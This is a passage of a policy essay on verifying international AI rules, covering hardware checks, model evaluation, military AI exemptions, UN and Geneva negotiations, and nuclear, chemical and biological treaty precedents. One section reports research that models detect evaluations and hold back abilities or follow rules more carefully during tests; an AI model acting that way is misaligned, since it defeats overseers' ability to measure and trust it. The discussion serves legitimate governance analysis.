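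Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. Unsolved problems include estimating how much power a given job should use and detecting code written to fool the repeat check. They also warn that a chip that reports violations could easily be abused to let someone switch it off from abroad, so they would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

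Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are fairly pessimistic, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss. If the effort started in January 2027, the tools would be ready in early 2032, well over a year after the fastest-moving new body could have its statute in force. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to be limited even after five years of work.

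The Oxford and RAND studies agree on most of this, but they are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage is an author of both. The RAND paper had not yet gone through formal peer review when it appeared. Their claim that the engineering is possible seems plausible, but it still needs to be tested by a well-funded team trying to cheat a working system, and neither study reports such a test.

Several weak methods could together meet the rival's requirement sooner. If three methods each had a 35 percent chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, at least one would succeed 73 percent of the time:

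1 − (1 − 0.35)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.73

The best argument for starting with power totals, chip records and interviews is that if each added an exposure of 0.1, the host would stay below its limit of 0.4. But methods often fail together. A government that could hide 11,000 chips from customs officials could probably also choose the staff who worked with those chips and tell them what to say in interviews.

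### Why capability is harder to inspect than material

All these tools deal with chips and computing, which are only a proxy for governments' actual concern, whether a model can do something dangerous. The only direct way to find out is to evaluate the model. National institutes and private testers already do this, usually with the developer's cooperation.

Plutonium weighs the same no matter who weighs it, but a model's measured ability depends on the test questions, the tools it may use and the time it gets. Its ability can also rise after the test if someone trains it a little more or combines it with other models. A good result proves that the model has an ability, but a poor result may only mean that the testers did not find it. It is therefore much harder for a state to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that a storeroom is empty.

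Rare behaviour adds to the difficulty. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses. Testers who try it 1,000 times have less than a 10 percent chance of seeing this:

1 − 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.095

If a model shows a behavior once in every 10,000 uses, the behavior will occur about 100 times when customers use the model a million times. Testers who make 30,000 attempts have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

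It is no longer safe to assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A model might hold back an ability or follow rules more carefully during a test. Running more tests does not solve this, because the model may recognise all of them.

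Rost contrasts AI models with a program that American courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The program's maker keeps its method secret, so a court could solve much of the problem by forcing the maker to publish it. Forcing an AI developer to hand over its model would not have the same effect. Rost argues that even an agency with full access to a model and its training records could not tell how the model will behave when nobody is testing it. He rated his cases alone and offers his broader conclusions as hypotheses, but he is probably right on this point.

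Evaluation also risks exposing both the host's model and the testers' questions. A developer that knew the questions in advance could train the model to pass. Questions about biological or cyber weapons may also be dangerous in themselves, and they reveal to the host what the other side's experts know. The shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could in principle run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score. It could also confirm that the model on sale was the one tested. But if nobody can look at both the model and the questions, it is hard to tell whether the test measured what it was meant to.

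An agreement should therefore not depend on a single test score. States could agree that a large enough training run triggers certain precautions, such as stronger security and outside monitoring, and that test scores can add to these precautions but never remove them. This would burden the developers of some harmless models, who would complain with some justification, but a model or its developer would gain much less from a misleadingly low score.

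Vaynman and Volpe suggest another way around the problem: restricting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Governments could agree never to use AI agents against hospitals or power stations, for example. Nobody would need to inspect a data centre, because a violation would show up in its effects, although investigators would still have to work out who was responsible. But states could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack that cuts off the electricity for a day, but it would not help with a system that its own developer could not stop.

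## What states have signed, refused and exempted on military AI

A ban on using AI agents against hospitals or power stations would need few inspectors, but states would first have to agree to it. Their short record on military AI consists of exemptions in civilian law, non-binding declarations, votes at the UN, a few understandings between the United States and China, and a long debate in Geneva over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

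### Exemptions in civilian AI law

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts any AI system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged. Legislators had little choice about that, because the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

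The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If K's maker sells the model to both hospitals and a defence ministry, K is still on the civilian market, so the maker must evaluate it and the European Commission can demand access. But the Act does not cover what the ministry does with its copy. If army engineers train K further on records of past air strikes and connect it to drones, the resulting system is exempt. The Commission has no right to see how that system performs, even if the army's tests reveal a dangerous ability that the hospitals' version shares. The company also would not have to tell the Commission about a version it built only for the army.

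The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Article 3 reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This exclusion follows the organisation's founding statute of 1949, which contains almost the same sentence.

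A government "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Each government decides which activities qualify. If an intelligence service used an AI system to search citizens' messages, ministers could call this national security, and the convention gives no outside body the power to inspect the system and dispute that claim.

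The AI Act's preamble justifies the military exemption partly on the grounds that international law is the better framework for AI used in lethal force. This division is sensible, because a product safety law is poorly suited to governing warfare. But other international texts on AI also exclude military uses, including the mandate of the UN's scientific panel and the General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which states adopted without a vote in March 2024. The division therefore works only if states are willing to write rules for military AI elsewhere.

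### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action there. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer "blueprint", which asked governments to keep humans involved in every decision about using nuclear weapons.

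The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed its 20 principles, which include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Ukraine were among the 35. The United States and China did not endorse the principles.

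The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. To illustrate this game theory term, suppose two rivals each decide whether to limit their military AI. If both do, each gains 3 points, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one accepts limits, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each government scores one point more by refusing, whatever its rival does, so both refuse and get 1 point each instead of 3.

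Fear of falling behind rivals explains well why states avoid binding limits, but it explains the refusals at A Coruña less well. The principles were voluntary, so a government that endorsed them could have dropped them as soon as a rival pulled ahead. Ukraine endorsed them in the middle of a war, although few countries have more to lose from holding back. Some delegates instead blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies. The principles were also more concrete than the earlier texts, which made them harder to endorse without intending to follow them.

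### Votes at the United Nations

Every UN member has a seat on the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The table shows how its members voted on autonomous weapons in three successive years and on two related subjects in 2025.

| Date | Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156 | 5 | 8 |
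| October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 |
| November 2025 | Military AI in general | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| November 2025 | AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 115 | 8 | 44 |

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported the first two results in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly usually confirms such resolutions a few weeks later with slightly different totals. In December 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

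The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that the five opponents in October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. The American position has hardened, since only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position carefully ambiguous. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that China says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe. China has left itself free to decide when that is.

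The vote totals on autonomous weapons barely changed, but the resolutions became more demanding. In 2025 the committee asked for the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. In 2026 it called for negotiations, and even so the resolution received seven more votes than in 2025. This is reasonable evidence that most governments want some rules.

Support was lower for the resolution that came closer to weapons states already have. In the other two votes in 2025, reported in Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, about 94 percent of the states voting backed the general resolution on military AI, but only 69 percent backed the one on nuclear command. Four nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, Britain and France, were among the states that opposed the nuclear resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First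 Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

Yet in 2022 the American, British and French governments had jointly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government may therefore vote no because it dislikes having others discuss its arsenal, even if it accepts the principle. A yes vote is also ambiguous, because these resolutions are recommendations and do not require the states that support them to change their weapons or admit inspectors. None of the 163 governments consented to inspection in October, and the vote is very weak evidence of how many would.

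### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Geneva conference of November 2026 was a harder test because its decisions could have led to binding law. Such a conference is held every five years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. But states with powerful armies take part because the others cannot outvote them, and any protocol the members adopt is therefore likely to include them. In 1995, the members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had put such weapons into service.

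Government experts had discussed autonomous weapons under the convention for more than a decade. Their previous mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025). They adopted those elements on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript (2026). The conference then had to decide what to do with them.

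Before the UN meeting on autonomous weapons opened, its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding text, and that Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating without first settling the legal form. A group of seven countries that included Austria, Brazil and Mexico wanted a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian account.

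Russia stopped the conference on the first morning by objecting to the role of observers, including the European Union, in the debate. No other state backed its demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russian diplomats complained of politically motivated statements by the EU, while campaigners thought Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own weapons in Ukraine. Infocom reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, and the members never carried out their planned review of how the convention was working.

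Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate changed behind closed doors.

| When | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
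| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for an organisation that supports a treaty, and some of his details come from informal conversations. But Thöni confirmed afterwards that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

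The final mandate gives the government experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. In 2028 they will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The experts and the members both decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block the recommendation, and either can later block the adoption of a protocol.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wants new law, who called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

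The diplomat's judgement seems about right. The experts may now draft an instrument rather than a list of its possible elements. This is a small step forward, but it took the members three years, and the states that opposed binding rules gave up nothing they had wanted to keep.

### What the two sides say

The United States argues that international humanitarian law already governs every weapon, so guidelines on how to apply it would be enough. Russia and Israel also consider the existing law sufficient. Russia gave few public reasons of its own in Geneva. Løvold reports that the head of its delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations.

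The American argument has some merit. Under existing law, an army must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before an attack. These duties apply whether a soldier fires a rifle or releases an autonomous drone.

Supporters of a treaty reply that these rules are too general. According to Anews, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. For example, an officer might send out a drone to destroy any air-defence radar it finds in an area of 100 square kilometres over the next 12 hours. When she launches it, the only radar she knows of is in an empty field, but nine hours later its crew has parked it beside a column of refugees. Her judgement about civilian harm, which was correct at launch, is now badly wrong. Existing law requires her to avoid disproportionate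 harm, but it doesn't limit how long or how widely the drone may search, and a protocol could add such a limit.

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control, and those designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, adds that states should act before armies come to rely on these systems. It may already be late for that, since semi-autonomous weapons have been used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Reports conflict on whether anyone has yet used a fully autonomous weapon to kill.

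American guidelines could also limit the officer's search to one hour, and governments could revise them faster than a treaty. But guidelines reassure a rival much less, because an army can abandon them during a war without telling anyone. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a state should be free to change the rules alone than about what good rules would contain.

Around 100 countries supported binding rules in Geneva, far fewer than the 163 that had voted for negotiations in New York. Much of the difference is because about 65 UN members do not belong to the convention. LB.ua reports that Ukraine either supported a protocol or was prepared to accept one. This is probably the best evidence that an army that depends on these weapons may accept limits on them, though Ukraine also has diplomatic reasons to side with the majority because it needs Western support.

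Countries that want a treaty could now negotiate one without the consensus rule. Campaigners have suggested the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. Canada led a similar move on anti-personnel mines in 1996, after members of the conventional weapons treaty had agreed only on modest restrictions. More than 120 states signed a complete ban the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they fear a Russian attack. Even governments that favour international rules may give them up when they feel threatened. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before its president launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

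A protocol on autonomous weapons would serve a different purpose from an AI oversight body. It would restrict how armies use force, whether or not the weapon contains AI, and some autonomous weapons contain none. It would not cover Model K's search for flaws in power-station software or the training of K's successor. The convention has no inspectors, so a government could sign the protocol and still refuse outsiders access to its data centres. A government could also reject the protocol because it values its drones, yet agree to report large training runs if its rivals did the same. The result in Geneva is therefore bad news for limits on military uses of AI, but only indirect evidence about whether states would accept oversight of models.

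### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed more easily in private meetings than at large conferences. In Lima in November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which contained much the same promise, so it probably objected to something else.

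The Lima understanding was the first of its kind between the two powers, but it is only one sentence long and does not define human control. The term arguably covers both an officer who has 90 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation and one who has an hour and three advisers. Neither country can check how the other's command system works.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a new dialogue would also cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert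 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Technical details matter in a hotline agreement. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in June 1963, they specified the cable routes and the equipment at each end, and the line opened ten weeks later. A hotline also depends on both sides being willing to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

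The two governments had planned their next exchange on AI for November, and Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is less clear whether their officials also held a working session on testing methods or alerts. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent and Xinhua, China's state news agency, and both accounts concern the leaders' conversation.

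The American and Chinese accounts differ. AsiaOne reported Bessent's claim about human involvement in military decisions, but the fuller wording quoted by Rediff is less sweeping. There he added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which leaves room for autonomy in minor ones. According to Xinhua, Xi said only that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, which could apply to civilian as well as military AI. Until the governments publish a joint text, it is safer to treat Bessent's version as the American understanding of the conversation.

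That same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This is consistent with his agreement with Xi, because an incident channel lets each side decide what to tell the other and so leaves American companies and forces free to act. Inspection would limit that freedom.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

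The US Defense Department has also faced limits from one of its suppliers. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use, and the department gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop both restrictions.

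Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale lawmakers had not foreseen. The department said it had no plans to use AI in either way, but it objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

Shortly before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement respected similar limits, but the contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied more on existing law to enforce those limits.

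Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law. Its judges gave more weight to the department's control over its technology during an armed conflict than to Anthropic's financial losses. Both decisions were preliminary, and neither established that a supplier can force an army to accept conditions on how it uses a model.

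The department's argument about democracy is serious. Voters did not choose Amodei, and an air force can hardly ask a company's permission in the middle of an operation. But the department could have let the contract end and bought from someone else. Instead, it also tried to cut Anthropic off from other government business, which gave every other supplier a reason not to insist on limits.

The dispute is an imperfect test of whether a state would accept outside oversight. Anthropic wanted to restrict what the department did, whereas an inspectorate might only check and report. The department had also worked under Anthropic's terms for months before it demanded new ones, so its refusal reflects the priorities of particular leaders as well as an army's permanent interests. Still, it fought hard over two uses that it said it did not intend, against an American company that already had access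 to its classified networks. The department would trust foreign inspectors much less at first, but they could offer it equivalent access to China's military laboratories, which Anthropic could not.

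## Should military AI be inside the body's remit?

The founders of an oversight body must decide early how much military work it should cover, because a defence ministry that rejects conditions from its own supplier is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. They could cover all of it, leave it out, include it but let armed forces protect some secrets, or ban the worst uses without sending inspectors. Governments have proposed or tried each of these for an earlier weapon.

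To compare them, suppose a company runs a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips. It uses 90,000 to train Model K's successor, which it plans to sell. A defence ministry uses the other 10,000, in a locked hall, to run a classified version of K that its engineers have trained further on cyberattacks.

### Everything inside: the Baruch Plan

In March 1946, consultants to the US State Department, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from building atomic bombs. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants instead wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the system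 collapsed.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN that June. The consultants had left out enforcement because they didn't want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch added it, demanding guaranteed punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He kept international ownership, which would help inspectors spot violations. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else seen running one would be giving "an unambiguous danger signal", as he said in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

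The dispute that followed was largely about sequence. Baruch offered that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a system of control was working. One of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. According to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would turn to measures for checking the ban afterwards.

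Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Under the sequence Baruch proposed, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and the state of its research while the United States kept its bombs. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that this asked the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining chips before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's sequence required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

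Small steps often help with this kind of problem. If two sides must each give up something worth 10 points, whoever goes first can lose all 10. If they take turns giving up 1 point, a side that is cheated loses only 1. But information is hard to divide this way. If the deal had collapsed, the United States could have reopened a bomb factory, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back the locations of its reactors once American bomber crews knew them.

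The Soviet position shifted during 1946. In July, Gromyko said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. By November, Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reproduces the cables behind this change, but cautions that they do not show that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and in October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside".

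At the end of December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union held a veto in the Security Council.

A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find so many causes of failure that removing one or two would have made little difference. American officials wanted the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years, though the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Soviet government feared that inspections would help the Americans plan an attack, and one of its scientific advisers expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice.

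If a body like Baruch's governed AI, its staff would run the whole data centre, including the locked hall. They would see the classified model and perhaps the targets of attacks being planned with it. A rival would have little to fear from this data centre, but would worry about a secret one elsewhere and about who controlled the body's staff. Countries with no advanced military AI might sign, but the United States and China almost certainly would not.

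The dispute over whether the survey or the limits should come first would also return. Because the United States has far more computing power for AI, China would see a survey of data centres before any limits as a search for its hidden capacity, and the United States would see limits before a survey as a demand to stop while China continued unobserved.

### Military use outside: nuclear safeguards

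The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 avoided this quarrel by exempting the existing arsenals from inspection. The five nuclear powers it recognises open civilian plants to inspectors only under voluntary offer agreements with the IAEA. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, explains in *Voluntary Offer Agreement* that they made these offers because countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. President Johnson made the American offer in 1967. The Soviet Union's agreement took effect only in 1985, and China's in 1989.

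Under these agreements, the state lists the facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA selects some of them. The US government lists only sites it judges to have no direct national security significance. More than 250 facilities licensed by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, have been on the list over the years, and the IAEA has inspected twelve of them since 1980. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the only facility under safeguards in Russia in 2022 was a storage site.

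Even a selected site may not stay under safeguards. The IAEA concluded for 2024 that material at these sites had remained in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements" (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). A nuclear-armed state can therefore remove material and still comply. The offers are almost useless as a check on the five arsenals, and were more useful as a concession to the states that had to accept full inspection.

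Those states have their own exemption, because the treaty bans them from making nuclear explosives but not from every military use of nuclear material. Paragraph 14 of their standard safeguards agreement lets a state take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military purpose after making an arrangement with the agency, as VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, explains. Its drafters had submarine reactors in mind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017). The state must tell the agency how much material it has taken out but does not have to reveal classified details of the submarine.

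A state still may not turn its submarine fuel into a bomb, but John Carlson, who once ran Australia's safeguards office, points out that the IAEA may be unable to verify that it hasn't (Carlson 2021). Critics call this a loophole. *The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* raises the concern that a state could remove material from safeguards for naval reactors and then divert some of it to weapons.

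Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from Britain and the United States could be the first real test. A critical document that the IAEA published in 2023 puts the fuel at two tonnes or more of uranium enriched to between 93 and 97.3 percent. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so at 95 percent enrichment the fuel would be equivalent to:

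2,000 × 0.95 ÷ 25 = 76 bombs

Australia says the reactors will arrive as sealed units, which would make the fuel very hard to remove. Its critics are more concerned about the precedent. In objections circulated through the IAEA in 2025, they called the transfer unprecedented and said that treating it like ordinary peaceful use was misleading and dangerous.

If an AI body left out military use, its inspectors would examine the 90,000 commercial chips but could not enter the locked military hall. A rival state would fear what was being done there. It would also fear that the company could take a defence contract, move the training run it least wanted inspected into the hall and call it military.

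The reporting rule in paragraph 14 suggests a partial remedy. The government could declare how many chips it had exempted, without saying what they did. Inspectors could compare the number with purchase records and the power supply to the hall. If each chip delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, as in the earlier example of a forbidden training run, the 10,000 exempt chips could complete a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in:

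5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about four years

A rival could probably accept that. If the government exempted another 40,000 chips, the time would fall to under ten months, and the new declaration would serve as a warning. But if the computing needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years the original 10,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in less than six months. The ceiling on exempt chips would therefore have to come down as methods improved.

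Many American allies would probably sign an agreement like this, and China might, since it already supports talks on AI within the UN. The United States would be harder to persuade.

### Inside, with protected secrets: chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers military sites as well as chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country, with as little as 12 hours' notice. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the accused state cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 member countries (31) vote to do so within 12 hours.

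Few armies would accept this if inspectors could look at everything. The host may therefore use managed access. It can put away papers, cover equipment, switch off computer screens and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening every room. If it keeps them out of part of the site, it must make every reasonable effort to address their suspicion another way.

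Negotiators took years to reach this arrangement. In 1984, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at short notice, and many people assumed the Soviet Union would refuse. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American military and intelligence officials began to worry about their own secret sites. By 1991, the United States wanted weaker rules than it had first proposed.

Trial inspections helped to settle the matter. In the late 1980s, British officials began holding mock challenge inspections at their own military sites, some of them highly sensitive. They found that a well-prepared host could usually protect its secrets and still show inspectors enough to answer an accusation. Other countries held trials at chemical plants. The trials let negotiators argue from experience about which areas had to stay closed to inspectors.

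American chemical manufacturers also helped, by advising the negotiators and later urging the Senate to approve the convention. Their reasons were partly commercial. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the manufacturers estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

But the two superpowers had also agreed to give up chemical weapons, having decided that they could largely do without them. Managed access protected their aircraft, warships and codes while inspectors looked for those weapons. With military AI, the secret a government most wants to protect may be the model that inspectors have come to examine, and hiding it from them would defeat the purpose of the visit.

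Managed access would therefore work best for a rule that inspectors can check without examining the model. At the example data centre, they could enter the locked hall, count the 10,000 covered chips and check the seals on devices that record total computing, without reading the classified model's files or watching it work. A rival would still fear what the model could do, but it would have better evidence that no large training run was hidden in the hall.

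Timing is a further problem. Under the convention, the host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country to let them into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime, and chemical traces are hard to remove completely. A model file of 2 terabytes, by contrast, could leave through a cable carrying 100 gigabits a second in:

2 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 8 ÷ 10<sup>11</sup> = 160 seconds

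A challenge inspection could uncover an undeclared data hall, because the chips would still be there after four and a half days. It would be a poor way to detect an undeclared model unless the chips kept records that the host could not erase.

A strong inspection right may also go unused. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first quarter-century. Governments may have feared retaliation, or the embarrassment of accusing another member and finding nothing. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Investigators established this without a challenge inspection, and members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council.

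I doubt either the United States or China would accept challenge inspections of military data centres today. They might accept a count of covered chips after trials at home. A government could start by asking officials with security clearances to play the foreign inspectors in one of its own classified data halls. It would learn which secrets the visit exposed without admitting any foreigners.

### A ban without inspectors: biological weapons

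The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1987, members have been expected to submit yearly reports on matters such as research centres and vaccine plants. The treaty allows work on dangerous microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes, so judging whether a government complies depends heavily on what it says its laboratories are for.

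The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly broke it. Its weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues, and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

In 1991, members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked experts to study how to verify its ban. Negotiators later drafted a protocol that would have required declarations from certain laboratories, visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Ambassador Donald Mahley argued that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The US government also said that visits would put companies' confidential information and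 American biodefence work at risk.

These complaints correspond to the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, and both can be true. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe and clean up quickly, while a visitor to a drug company might learn very valuable trade secrets. American drug makers opposed routine visits, whereas chemical manufacturers had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Mahley's first complaint would also apply to a civilian-only AI body, because states could legitimately leave exempt military facilities undeclared.

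Six weeks after the rejection, American newspapers revealed that US agencies had run secret biodefence projects. In one, the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, and they may have been right, but foreign governments had no way to check.

An AI treaty of this kind might ban models built to design biological weapons. Nobody would visit the example data centre, so the defence ministry could keep such a model in its locked hall and call it a tool for developing vaccines. A rival would have to rely on spies and defectors to detect it. Nearly every government could sign, including one that intended to cheat. The ban might still be worth having, because it would give honest officials a reason to refuse an order and help defectors recognise a crime, but it would do little to persuade a suspicious rival to slow down.

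### Would the great powers join a civilian-only body?

Supporters of a civilian-only body argue that it is the only kind the great powers will join. The nuclear precedent supports this. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to put all nuclear activities under international control, but all five nuclear-weapon states later accepted some safeguards once their weapons were exempt.

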